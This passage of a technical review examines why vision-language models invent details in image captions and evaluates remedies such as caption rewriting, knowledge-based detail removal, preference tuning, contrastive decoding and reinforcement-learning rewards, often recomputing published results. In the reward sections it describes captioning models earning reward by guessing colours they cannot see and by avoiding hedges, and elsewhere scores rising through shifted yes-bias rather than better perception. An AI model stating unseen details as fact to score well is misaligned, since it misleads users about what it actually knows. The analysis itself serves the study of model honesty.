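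Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), with Lindsey as an adviser, defend the original finding in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found that in Gemma 3 27B, features that respond to the disturbance from an inserted pattern suppress others that produce a default "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of the model. For some pairs of concepts, the model reported something whether the researchers inserted a pattern or its exact opposite. That is hard to explain if the pattern just pushes the model towards "yes", since its opposite should then push towards "no". But it would fit the explanation in *Introspection or entropy?*, because either pattern could weaken a confident "no".

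Even if Lindsey's interpretation is right, the ability may not help much with captions. It lets the model detect disturbances to its normal activity. An expectation that aeroplanes are white is part of that activity, so the most plausible false details might be the hardest to notice.

### How a caption differs from a memory

The witness can't go back to the shed, but a captioning model has the image in its input for every word it writes, so giving the wrong colour isn't forgetting in the usual sense. Lietzow and colleagues cite earlier work in which visual information weakens in a model's later layers, but that loss happens within a single step, and the model can draw on the image again in the next one.

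Boundary extension can appear almost at once, even while people are copying a picture. An error about what was visible therefore doesn't require a long delay, so the lack of a delay is a weaker objection than it may seem. The comparison with long-term memory is still weak.

Training is a more serious difference. The witness is normally trying to report what she saw, and she can check more carefully when a mistake would matter. A captioning model learns from examples, and a training caption that says "a white aeroplane" doesn't show whether the writer saw the colour or assumed it. A model like MiniGPT-4, whose training favoured detail, could write "white" simply because captions usually include a colour. That error wouldn't require any confusion about where the colour came from.

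A model might still learn to make such a check with suitable training. Macar and colleagues found that before preference tuning, OLMo 3.1 32B couldn't tell trials with an inserted concept from trials without one. Preference tuning gave it some ability to do so, but ordinary training on the preferred answers alone didn't. The trials tested inserted concepts, so the result is only a hint about what might work for captions.

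### Predictions from the human experiments

If models make source errors for the same reasons as people, the human findings should carry over:

| Prediction for models | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Asking for the source of each detail reduces false details | Indirect, from questions about visible and usual colours |
| Requiring a precise answer adds false details | Indirect, from names and inserted concepts |
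| A delay makes source judgements worse | Ranjan and colleagues found this for the models' own words |
| Models mistake their own closely related words for the user's more often | Ranjan and colleagues found little sign of this |
| Confidence is a poor guide to the source | True after a delay, but not always within a single exchange |

The wording of a question can change which source a model uses, as it did in the strawberry questions, but this directs the model before it answers. In the human source test, people attribute each item to a source afterwards. The equivalent for a caption would be to have the model write it and then mark each detail as visible or assumed.

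Afendulev and colleagues' results suggest a problem with asking the source question after the caption is finished. Their models didn't go back to the document to answer it, so a captioning model might not go back to the image either. It could instead repeat whatever its earlier state indicated, including the mistake. Asking for the source before each detail, or asking about each detail in a fresh conversation, might work better. Any such test should also count the true details the model leaves out, since the source test seems mainly to have made Nuest's students more cautious.

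A model can sometimes give the coarse answer correctly when it doesn't have to supply the detail. In one variant of their experiment, Macar and colleagues offered a reward for detecting an insertion but penalised naming any concept. The models still detected some insertions and made no false claims. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "Pickleball" when continuing a sentence, not in a chat where it could decline. Lederman and Mahowald asked what the inserted thought was about, which may have encouraged the guesses of "apple". For images, a direct test would be to ask for the colour of a distant aeroplane with and without the option to say that it's too far away to tell.

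People who are forced to invent an answer may also later remember it as something they saw. A model's invented detail stays in the conversation, where later answers can draw on it. If models often attribute their own words to the user, they might also treat an invented colour as something the user told them. Ranjan and colleagues' results with word pairs make this plausible, but the researchers didn't test it with descriptions of images.

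### Are these source errors?

One argument for the term is that if "white" came from expectation and the caption presents it as visible, the caption gives the detail the wrong source. People mostly judge sources quickly and automatically, so the model's lack of a deliberate check doesn't rule out the comparison. Language models also seem to keep some trace of where an answer came from, which they can use when asked.

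The main argument against the term is that a captioning model may never judge the source. In the experiments, models report a source when asked or select one as they answer, but the experiments don't show a model wrongly judging that "white" was visible before writing it.

Some details also have no single source that could be mistaken for another. With the dimly lit hydrant, both the picture and the expectation affected the probability of "red". Mistaking expectation for sight also doesn't explain errors that come from the image itself, such as misbinding and confusion between similar shades.

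So "source error" seems a fair description of some false details, but it isn't yet a good explanation of them. A classifier like Brink and colleagues' could help test whether it explains them, if the classifier worked on images. Researchers could train it on colours the model must have taken from the picture, such as the blue of a recoloured strawberry, and on colours the model had to guess because the picture hid them. They could then apply it to false colours in ordinary captions. If the model's internal state for a false colour looked like its state for a visible one, the error would resemble the witness's vivid but false memory. If it looked like the state for a guess, the model would have had the information needed to mark the colour as uncertain but not used it.

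## What does training on rewritten captions change?

If a model names colours it can't see because its training captions usually mention a colour, an obvious remedy is to change the captions. Researchers have tried this in several ways. In one of the earliest attempts, in 2023, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite image descriptions without seeing the images. The models they trained on the new captions scored better on tests for false details, even though this kind of rewriting seems more likely to add false details than to remove them.

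### Five new captions for each picture

Their method, ReCaption, starts with 500 of the descriptions that MiniGPT-4's developers had checked by hand. ChatGPT first extracts the verbs, nouns and adjectives from a description. For a picture of ducks, the list includes "ducks", "flying" and "right". Given a second prompt, ChatGPT writes sentences that contain all the listed words. Wang and colleagues ran this second prompt five times per description, with a setting that lets the wording vary. They used the resulting 2,500 captions, each paired with its image, to fine-tune mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA, MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4.

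The fine-tuning is ordinary. The model receives the picture and learns to give a higher probability to each successive word of the new caption. The training includes no signal about which words are true.

Some details in the rewritten captions are probably false. Wang and colleagues write that the second prompt draws on ChatGPT's "imagination", and they accept that a list of keywords doesn't record how the keywords relate to each other. A list for the aeroplane picture might contain "small", "large", "flying", "parked" and "runway", and ChatGPT could easily describe the wrong aeroplane as parked.

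### Why might this work?

One hypothesis is that the model learns what the five captions have in common. The listed words appear in every version, while ChatGPT's additions vary. Suppose the list includes "lake", and the five captions contain "a lake", "a lake", "a calm lake", "a misty lake" and "a wide lake". Training pushes the model's probabilities towards these frequencies, so after "a" it would give "lake" 40 per cent and each adjective 20 per cent. A model that always writes the most probable word would write "a lake". The same model trained on only the third caption would write "a calm lake".

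The listed words are also based on the picture, because they come from a description that a person checked. From many pictures, the model can learn what ducks look like, but it can't learn to predict from the image which adjective ChatGPT will happen to add.

By the same reasoning, the method should fail when most of the rewritten captions share an invented detail. If four of the five captions called the lake "calm", the model would learn "calm" almost as readily as "lake". ChatGPT is most likely to repeat plausible details, so the model would still learn the most plausible inventions. A model that samples words according to their probabilities would also still add an adjective to three lakes in five.

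Some of the results fit this hypothesis. MiniGPT-4 improved much less when Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite each description without the keyword step. Scores also rose with the number of rewrites per image. But more rewrites also mean more training data, and Wang and colleagues did not include a comparison with a model tuned on the 500 original descriptions. A direct test would identify ChatGPT's additions and check whether the tuned model picks up the repeated ones more often than the rest.

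### Recounting the results

F1 rose for all four models on FGHE, the researchers' test of 200 yes-or-no questions about details. Because F1 favours models that often answer yes, the underlying counts are more informative. The paper gives only percentages, so the counts here are reconstructed.

MiniGPT-4's original scores fit a test of 83 questions, not 200. Its recall of 63.27 per cent is 31 out of 49, its precision of 59.62 per cent is 31 out of 52, and its accuracy of 53.01 per cent is 44 out of 83. The scores would also fit 166 questions, but only if every count were even. The scores for mPLUG-Owl fit 135 questions and those for LLaVA fit 139. The paper doesn't explain why these totals are below 200, though the researchers may have dropped questions that a model didn't answer clearly. No set of counts fits MultiModal-GPT, because its recall of 83.73 per cent after tuning is impossible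 with 100 or fewer questions whose right answer is yes.

These are the reconstructed results before and after tuning:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | F1 | F1 from always saying yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31 → 41 of 49 | 21 → 25 of 34 | 0.04 → 0.35 | 61.4 → 71.3 | 74.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 65 → 66 of 77 | 48 → 40 of 58 | 0.07 → 0.57 | 68.4 → 72.1 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA | 78 → 70 of 78 | 60 → 37 of 61 | unclear → 1.00 | 72.2 → 75.7 | 71.9 |

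MiniGPT-4 had the largest gain in F1, but it accepted four more false details as well as ten more true ones. Its bias towards yes grew, as $c$ went from about −0.3 to −0.8. Answering yes to everything would have given it a higher F1.

The result for mPLUG-Owl is more encouraging, since it had eight fewer false alarms and one more hit. LLaVA changed the most. Before tuning, it answered yes to all but one question. Afterward, it rejected 24 of the 61 false details and only eight of the 78 true ones, so the tuned model can clearly distinguish some true details from false ones. But it might have been able to do this before tuning, since answering yes to nearly everything would have hidden the ability. In that case, tuning may mainly have raised its threshold for answering yes.

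The samples are so small that the gains in $d'$, about 0.3 for MiniGPT-4 and about 0.5 for mPLUG-Owl, could be chance. The standard error of each change is about 0.4 if the runs before and after tuning are treated as independent. Wang and colleagues conclude that ReCaption helps more with attributes and behaviour than with relations between objects, but that difference could also be chance, because it relies on F1 scores from even fewer questions.

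The evidence is better for objects. On the 3,000 questions of POPE, $d'$ calculated from the published percentages rose from about 0.27 to 0.45 for MiniGPT-4 and from 0.89 to 1.05 for mPLUG-Owl. These gains are small but probably not due to chance. ReCaption may therefore have made the models slightly better at telling which objects are present, but its effect on details is still uncertain.

### Removing details that a model can't see

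KnowAda, the method that Yanuka and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, takes almost the opposite approach. It removes details from training captions if the model seems unable to see them. It works in four steps:

1. Gemini turns a caption into questions, typically about 13.
2. The model that is due for training looks at the image and answers each question ten times.
3. Gemini compares the answers with the caption and marks them right or wrong.
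4. If the share of wrong answers is above a threshold, Gemini edits the detail out of the caption.

In the paper's example, a caption describes three limousines parked under a monorail in Las Vegas. The model gives the right number in only four of its ten attempts. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the number counts as unknown, so "three limousines" becomes "vehicles". Similarly, "the Sahara hotel" becomes "a hotel". Like the wider intervals that Goldsmith's students chose, the new caption is less precise, but the model is more likely to be able to get it right.

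The main experiments used a stricter threshold of 20 per cent, so three wrong answers out of ten were enough to remove a detail. This cut the average human-written caption from 122 words to about 81 for LLaVA-7B. The researchers then tuned three models on the original captions and on the edited ones. The table compares the human-rated precision and recall of the captions each tuned model wrote for 20 images.

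| Model and source of training captions | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-7B, people | 66.6 → 82.9 | 48.1 → 31.8 | 109 → 55 |
| TinyLLaVA, people | 51.8 → 65.5 | 31.4 → 22.5 | 100 → 53 |
| PaliGemma, people | 79.6 → 81.7 | 43.2 → 38.9 | 62 → 65 |
| LLaVA-7B, Gemini | 80.7 → 84.2 | 65.3 → 47.4 | 79 → 54 |
| TinyLLaVA, Gemini | 47.9 → 66.0 | 40.8 → 40.9 | 71 → 51 |
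| PaliGemma, Gemini | 81.0 → 81.6 | 67.8 → 61.2 | 72 → 54 |

Training on edited human captions halved the length of LLaVA-7B's captions. Annotators counted about a third fewer true claims in them and two-thirds fewer false ones. That is better than cutting claims at random, but the model would get some of the same benefit just by stopping earlier, since Yanuka and colleagues found more errors towards the end of captions. PaliGemma improved by two points or less, and it was the only model whose output didn't get shorter with human captions.

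The researchers compared KnowAda with two simpler ways of shortening the training captions. One deleted whole sentences, and the other asked Gemini to remove difficult details without testing the model. Both gave a worse balance of precision and recall than KnowAda.

A third comparison is more revealing. Instead of removing the details that LLaVA-7B got wrong, the researchers removed details at random. These are the automatic scores:

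| Training captions | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 39.4 | 33.7 | 109 |
| Random details removed | 57.9 | 23.9 | 55 |
| Unknown details removed | 58.9 | 25.8 | 55 |

Yanuka and colleagues interpret this as evidence that details the model doesn't know cause errors, because removing them worked better. But removing details at random produced nearly all of the gain in precision. (Elsewhere the paper gives 56.9 for what seems to be the same KnowAda model, which would put it slightly behind random removal.) Using tests of the model's knowledge to choose which details to remove preserved about two more points of recall than random removal. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on plainer captions, whichever details are missing.

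It is less clear why deleting whole sentences worked worse than deleting scattered details. Perhaps the remaining sentences were as detailed as before, so the model learned to write less but not to write more plainly.

### Learning unfamiliar facts

KnowAda's rationale comes partly from research on text. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer across ten different prompts, even with 16 random samples for each.

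The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it got worse at answering other questions. The researchers summarised the relationship as

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. The formula gives an accuracy of about 44 per cent for a model that has learned a whole set of known facts, and about 29 per cent for one that has learned a whole set of unknown facts.

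The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After brief training on unknown facts alone, it still answered 95.6 per cent of its most familiar questions correctly, but this fell to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data. Gekhman and colleagues treat such wrong answers as a stand-in for hallucinations. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to give answers its existing knowledge doesn't support, and then does the same on other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later reported a similar effect, in which newly learned answers also became more probable in unrelated contexts.

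When training stopped at the best point, usually after five to ten passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. This might explain why KnowAda barely beat random removal. Yanuka and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B for only three passes, which may have been too few for the unknown details to do much harm. The comparison is loose, since a pass through long captions isn't equivalent to a pass through one-word answers.

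The text experiments also suggest that KnowAda's strict threshold might remove some of the most useful details to train on. PaLM did best after training on facts that it sometimes got right, with an overall accuracy of 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent after training on facts that it always got right. KnowAda's threshold removes a detail that the model gets right seven times out of ten.

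### Rewriting captions at scale

ReCaption used 500 images, but developers now rewrite captions for the far larger datasets used in pre-training, generally with models that can see the images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using a specially tuned 32B model to write fuller captions from each image and its original web text. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a similar step designed to preserve the facts in the source text. *FineViT* (2026) describes dividing about a billion images at random among three captioning models to avoid the bias of any single one. If the hypothesis about repetition is right, this should help, because a detail that one model tends to invent would appear in only some of the captions.

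Rewriting at this scale can also spread errors. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o check 1,000 captions from Recap-DataComp-1B, an earlier dataset of rewritten captions. Only 29.7 per cent of the captions were free of false details, and about a quarter of all details were false.

The researchers tuned Qwen2-VL-7B to write better captions, using about 43,000 examples that GPT-4o had drafted and people had reviewed. The tuned model then wrote eight captions for each of several hundred thousand images. A separate system picked the best and worst of these, and preference tuning trained the model to favour the best. The researchers balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected captions so that the model couldn't improve just by writing less. On the same images as the earlier dataset, 73.3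 per cent of the new captions had no false details, and there were nearly as many details per caption as before (6.6 compared with 7.0).

Zhang and colleagues then trained new models on 20 million captions from each source. The models' captions were close in quality to the ones they were trained on. Of the captions written by models trained on Recap-DataComp-1B, 33.8 per cent were free of false details, compared with 73.9 per cent for models trained on the new captions.

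Cleaner captions had less effect on other abilities. Another model trained on captions from the unmodified Qwen2-VL-7B, and 65.1 per cent of its captions were free of false details. Across 15 tests, the model trained on the cleaner captions beat it by about one point on average, but more than half of that difference came from the caption score itself. On the other 14 tests, the gain averaged about half a point. Training on cleaner captions seems to have taught the model to write more accurate captions without making it much better at answering questions about images.

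A low error rate can be misleading. In one test, 68.4 per cent of the captions from a model trained on the short texts that websites attach to images were free of false details. After some general instruction training, this fell to 39.3 per cent, probably because the model had been writing very short captions and then learned to write longer ones. The figure for the model trained on the cleaner captions fell only from 73.9 to 71.9 per cent.

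### Correcting captions against the image

A caption can also be corrected after a model writes it. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 received captions and the exact words that were false in them. Even without the images, it reduced invented objects from 7.0 to 0.8 per cent of all objects mentioned. With the images, it more often replaced a false word with a correct one instead of deleting it.

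In practice, something has to find the false words first. The method in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) splits a caption into simple claims, shows a vision-language model the image and asks whether each claim is true or false. It then calculates

$$h = -\log\bigl(\max(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}},\ \epsilon)\bigr)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. If the model gives "true" 90 per cent and "false" 10 per cent, $h$ is 0.22. If the split is 55 to 45, $h$ is 2.3. The method keeps claims with a low enough $h$, and a language model rewrites the caption from them. The obvious weakness is that a checker with a bias towards "true" would let false details through.

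Corrected captions can also serve as training data. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 describe images and used other models to check the objects, attributes and relations in each description. Two checkers had to agree before a detail counted as true or false. LLaVA then corrected its own description and added missing details, and the checkers checked the new version. The researchers used about 5,200 pairs of original and corrected descriptions for preference tuning.

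This type of tuning minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the corrected description, $y^-$ is the original, $\pi_0$ gives their probabilities before tuning and $\pi$ gives them during tuning. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls whenever the corrected description gains probability relative to the original, whatever the reason. If another model wrote the correction, LLaVA can lower the loss by copying that model's style. If LLaVA wrote both versions, the facts make up more of the difference.

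The results fit that explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B invented at least one object in 51.4 per cent of its descriptions before this training, 12.2 per cent after training on its own corrections, and 38.4 per cent after training on GPT-4V's. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because LLaVA had the checkers' findings and GPT-4V doesn't seem to have had them.

The tuned model also said less. On a separate benchmark, it mentioned 40.8 per cent of the objects it should have, down from 50.5 per cent. Yes-or-no questions about details are a better guide to whether it recognised more. These are the percentages correct before and after tuning:

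| | Attributes | Number | Actions | Relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.7 → 80.4 | 80.7 → 81.0 | 84.2 → 87.0 | 58.5 → 66.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.9 → 79.6 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 85.7 → 87.8 | 63.0 → 77.5 |

Both models got better at describing relations, which is the strongest sign here that training on corrected descriptions does more than shorten the models' output. But without separate hit and false-alarm rates, a change in response bias could explain some of the improvement. On attributes, the smaller model improved slightly and the larger one got slightly worse. The larger model also became much worse at reading text in images.

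### Rewarding accurate captions

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several captions for an image and training favours the ones that score best. The result depends heavily on how the captions are scored. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues point out in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) that if the score counts only invented objects, a model can score well by naming fewer objects. They instead used an F1 score for objects, which also counts the ones a caption leaves out. This reduced invented objects in InstructBLIP's captions by up to 41 per cent. Like CHAIR, though, the F1 score does not measure errors in colours or actions.

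*CapRL* (2025) introduced a reward that does cover details. A language model that can't see the image answers multiple-choice questions about it using only the caption, and the captioning model is rewarded for each right answer. A caption that mentions a red frisbee, for example, helps with a question about the frisbee's colour. The tuned 3B model wrote captions about as informative as those of a 72B model. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and added a penalty for very long captions, since a model could otherwise earn rewards by listing everything that might come up.

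Even with that penalty, the reward can encourage guessing. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure that a distant aeroplane is white. If the caption says it is white, the reader will answer a question about the colour correctly 60 per cent of the time. If the caption leaves the colour out, the reader has to guess among four options and will be right about 25 per cent of the time. The model therefore earns more reward by naming a colour whenever it is more than 25 per cent sure. If no question asks about the colour, naming the wrong one usually doesn't lower the reward. *CCCaption* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has made captions wordy and led to severe hallucinations, and describes a method that rewards completeness and correctness separately.

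The most detailed comparison of rewards is in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which describes experiments on Qwen3-VL-32B. When Gemini-3-Pro gave each caption a single overall score, the model soon made fewer false claims, but its captions became much shorter and left out more. The alternative was to have Gemini list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, and check each one against the image. One version of the reward is

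$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{W D}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the weighted errors in the model's caption and in the reference, $D$ is the number of differences, and $W$ is the weight of the most serious kind of error. A caption with fewer or less serious errors than the reference scores above one half.

Changing the weights for the three levels of severity shows the trade-off directly. These are averages per caption on 160 test images:

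| Weights, from minor to serious | False claims | Missing facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the captions made fewer false claims, they left more out. But reinforcement learning with the middle weights also seems to have improved them in some respects. The researchers had first tuned the model on Gemini's captions for two million images. After reinforcement learning, its F1 score rose from 57.9 to 64.2 for spatial relations and from 44.1 to 49.8 for numbers. Leaving more out wouldn't normally raise an F1 score, because it lowers recall. The score for colour barely changed, from 71.0 to 71.7.

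Tuning on Gemini's captions also made the model worse at answering questions about images. Its average score on five tests fell from 66.9 to 58.2, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 63.5. The original Qwen model, trained with another version of the reward but without that tuning, scored 67.5. Gemini's captions may have included details that Qwen couldn't see, as KnowAda's rationale would suggest. But the model might also have got worse at answering questions after so much practice at writing captions, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

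The reward in *ClaimDiff-RL* also discourages hedging. The judge treats a vague answer as an error when the image is clear. The reward also penalises any caption that uses phrases such as "possibly" or "might be" more often than a small allowance permits, whether or not the image is clear. Once a caption has used up its allowance, a model that is unsure of an aeroplane's colour does better to state one or leave it out than to express doubt.

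## Does such training make a model more honest?

Suppose MiniGPT-4, after training on new captions, no longer called the small aeroplane white and blue. It might have learned that the paint is too far away to see. Or it might have learned to write fewer adjectives, in which case it would also leave out the colour of an aeroplane right in front of the camera. Only the first change would make it more honest. A lower error rate can't distinguish the two, but five tests can help:

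| What should happen after training | What this would rule out |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitivity rises | A general tendency to say no, or to say less |
| The gain depends on having the image | Better guessing from the text |
| The gain carries over to new forms of question | Practice at one kind of test |
| The model says it can't tell, or is less precise, when the evidence is weak | Being equally vague, or equally detailed, about everything |
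| The model stands by its details when asked about each one separately | Details that only fill out a sentence |

It is unclear whether caption rewriting improves even sensitivity, and the evidence for other methods is better. ReCaption's gains on details could be due to chance, and removing details at random produced most of KnowAda's gain in precision.

### Higher scores from shifted answers

Contrastive decoding, a popular remedy for invented objects, requires no training. Like NoLan, it doubles the model's usual logits and subtracts a second set, in this case from running the model on a damaged input such as a noisy image. The second set is meant to represent the model's expectations.

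Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that this mostly makes LLaVA-1.5-7B say yes more often. Half of POPE's questions have yes as the right answer, so the published accuracy and share of yes answers are enough to work out the false-alarm rate and $d'$:

| Questions | Decoding | Said yes (%) | Accuracy (%) | False alarms (%) | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
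| COCO, random | Ordinary | 39.2 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 2.75 |
| COCO, random | Contrastive | 46.4 | 88.6 | 7.8 | 2.46 |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 54.0 | 80.9 | 23.1 | 1.77 |
| GQA, adversarial | Contrastive | 63.3 | 78.0 | 35.3 | 1.74 |

On the COCO questions, the model had been saying yes too rarely, so a push towards yes raised its accuracy. But the model also said yes to nearly four times as many absent objects, and its sensitivity fell. On the GQA questions, which use another set of images, it had already been saying yes too often, so the push lowered its accuracy. Yin and colleagues got gains similar to those from contrastive decoding by adding an instruction to answer yes if possible.

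Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked at what the subtraction does inside the same model. When the model wrongly said yes, contrasting with a noisy image pushed it further towards yes 96.5 per cent of the time. Adding the same constant to the score for every question, regardless of the image, raised accuracy from 85.5 to 86.9 per cent, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tested.

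The results for captions were no better. With contrastive decoding, 57.2 per cent of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object, about the same as when the model sampled words according to their probabilities (57.4) and worse than when it always chose the most probable word (50.0). Replacing the subtracted logits with random noise gave 51.4 per cent.

These experiments tested objects, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with colours. Contrastive decoding raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's false-alarm rate from 33.8 to 38.0 per cent while its F1 stayed at 73.7. Other methods make models more cautious instead. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) attributes part of the improvement from its method, SAFE, to shorter, more cautious output.

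### Training on one altered detail

FINER-Tuning, the training method that Xiao and colleagues published with their benchmark, targets partial confabulation more directly. A language model, Phi-4, changes one detail in a phrase from a long image caption, producing pairs such as a car with a yellow bumper and a car with a chrome bumper. The model being trained receives the image with one question about the true phrase and another about the false one. Preference tuning teaches it to rank the right answer to each question above the wrong one.

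The researchers tuned four models on 40,000 to 160,000 such examples. These are the percentages of question pairs that each model got right on FINER-CompreCap before and after:

| | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | "What" questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 25.3 → 48.4 | 13.0 → 38.4 | 7.6 → 24.2 | 15.3 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 69.2 → 71.4 | 62.5 → 67.0 | 30.1 → 38.3 | 28.9 → 34.8 |
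| InternVL-3.5 (8B) | 75.0 → 77.1 | 72.5 → 78.9 | 49.8 → 64.1 | 23.5 → 34.2 |
| InternVL-3.5 (14B) | 74.5 → 80.0 | 68.1 → 78.9 | 47.0 → 71.2 | 21.8 → 30.1 |

Every score rose. The paper highlights the 14B model's gain of 24.2 points on relations, though LLaVA-1.6 gained slightly more on attributes.

It is harder to say how much of this is sensitivity. A model that always says yes scores zero under paired scoring, but a model can still raise its score by adjusting its threshold for saying yes, without becoming more sensitive. Suppose a hypothetical model accepts 98 per cent of true descriptions and rejects 48 per cent of false ones. If its errors are independent, it gets 0.98 × 0.48, or 47 per cent, of the pairs right. With the same sensitivity (a $d'$ of 2.0) and no bias, it would get 84 per cent of each kind right, and 71 per cent of the pairs. The real test also requires choosing the right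 correction, but the 14B model's gain on relations, from 47.0 to 71.2, could still come largely from saying yes less often.

Results on POPE show some of this extra caution. InternVL-3.5-8B's accuracy rose from 85.0 to 86.6 per cent on the adversarial questions but fell from 93.3 to 92.7 on the random ones. Both sets ask about the same objects labelled as present, so the model probably rejected more of those. With Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, however, accuracy rose on both sets, so some of the objects it newly rejected may not have been in the images.

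Free descriptions offer a check that doesn't depend on a yes-or-no threshold. On AMBER, a test that includes image descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL and the two InternVL models improved very slightly after tuning. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The models also mentioned at least as many of the real objects as before, so they didn't improve by saying less.

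HaloQuest, a set of open questions about images, shows most clearly what the models learned. InternVL-3.5-8B's score rose from 64.4 to 80.7 on questions with a false premise and from 51.2 to 66.9 on questions that the image couldn't answer. Its score on visually difficult questions fell from 66.5 to 65.9, and none of the other three models improved on these. The training seems to have taught the models to notice faulty questions without improving their ability to interpret images. That still matters for honesty, because an honest model has to recognise what it can't see.

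### New kinds of question

Two earlier methods, RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF, which Xiao and colleagues describe as using human preferences to reduce hallucinations, got only 1.6 and 1.1 per cent of FINER's relation pairs right, while choosing at random would have given 4 per cent. A score below chance suggests that a model tends to give the same answer to both versions of a question, probably "yes".

This may be a failure to transfer, but it may also reflect the methods' base models, which are old and weak. LLaVA-1.6 scored only 7.6 per cent on the same questions before FINER-Tuning. Xiao and colleagues don't give FINER scores for the two older models before their preference training, so we can't tell whether the training helped, harmed or had no effect.

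RLAIF-V, which uses another model's judgements as preferences, allows a fairer comparison because the paper also tests its base model, OmniLMM-12B. The training raised the HaloQuest score from 39.9 to 62.4. But accuracy fell from 88.0 to 87.7 per cent on POPE and from 79.0 to 76.3 on DASH, a yes-or-no test with deliberately difficult images. On AMBER's questions, accuracy fell from 94.2 to 90.2 per cent for attributes but rose from 80.7 to 85.7 for relations. Learning to give better open answers didn't reliably help the model judge a detail someone else suggested.

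FINER-Tuning transferred better. Qwen2.5-VL and the InternVL models improved or held steady on all eight other hallucination tests, while LLaVA-1.6 lost about half a point on two. But many of the gains were only one or two points, much smaller than those on FINER.

Practice with the benchmark's question style probably explains part of that difference. Xiao and colleagues used five question templates to keep the models from learning a single wording, but one of the five is the benchmark's own ("Can you see … in this image?"). The other four differ from it by a few words, and all five use answers that begin "Yes" or "No, but". The researchers also trained InternVL-3.5-8B on one type of question at a time, always with 160,000 examples. The table shows the change in its score on each type, in percentage points:

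| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | +4.6 | +4.5 | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| Attributes | −2.9 | +4.8 | +7.0 | +1.0 |
| Relations | −5.0 | +1.1 | +16.9 | −1.4 |
| "What" questions | +1.7 | +3.4 | +5.2 | +21.0 |

Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general way of rejecting false details. The results partly support this, since training on any other type raised the relation score by 4 to 7 points. But training on relations raised it by 17, so only about a third of the gain carried over. The "what" questions better test whether the gain carries over to a new form of question, because the other three types share the same wording. Training on those three types changed the "what" score by between −1.4 and +3.2 points, while training on "what" questions raised it by 21.0.

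### Learning from the picture

Preference tuning on images can work without the images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tuned a small model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 preference examples, once with the pictures and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, a set of open questions about images. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because tuning with the pictures had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, which left little gain to lose.

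Their remedy, mDPO, adds pairs in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes. The model has to give the answer a higher probability with the full picture than with a small random crop of it. On AMBER, ordinary preference tuning barely changed the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained errors (34.7 to 34.5 per cent), while mDPO lowered it to 24.5. The tuned model mentioned about as many of the real objects as before, so it didn't just say less. Bunny's error rate fell further, from 64.9 to 37.7 per cent, but its coverage of real objects also fell, from 75.6 to 67.4. mDPO also changes the training objective in another way, so the image pairs may not account for all of the improvement. *CHiP* (2025) also reports a benefit from adding preferences between images.

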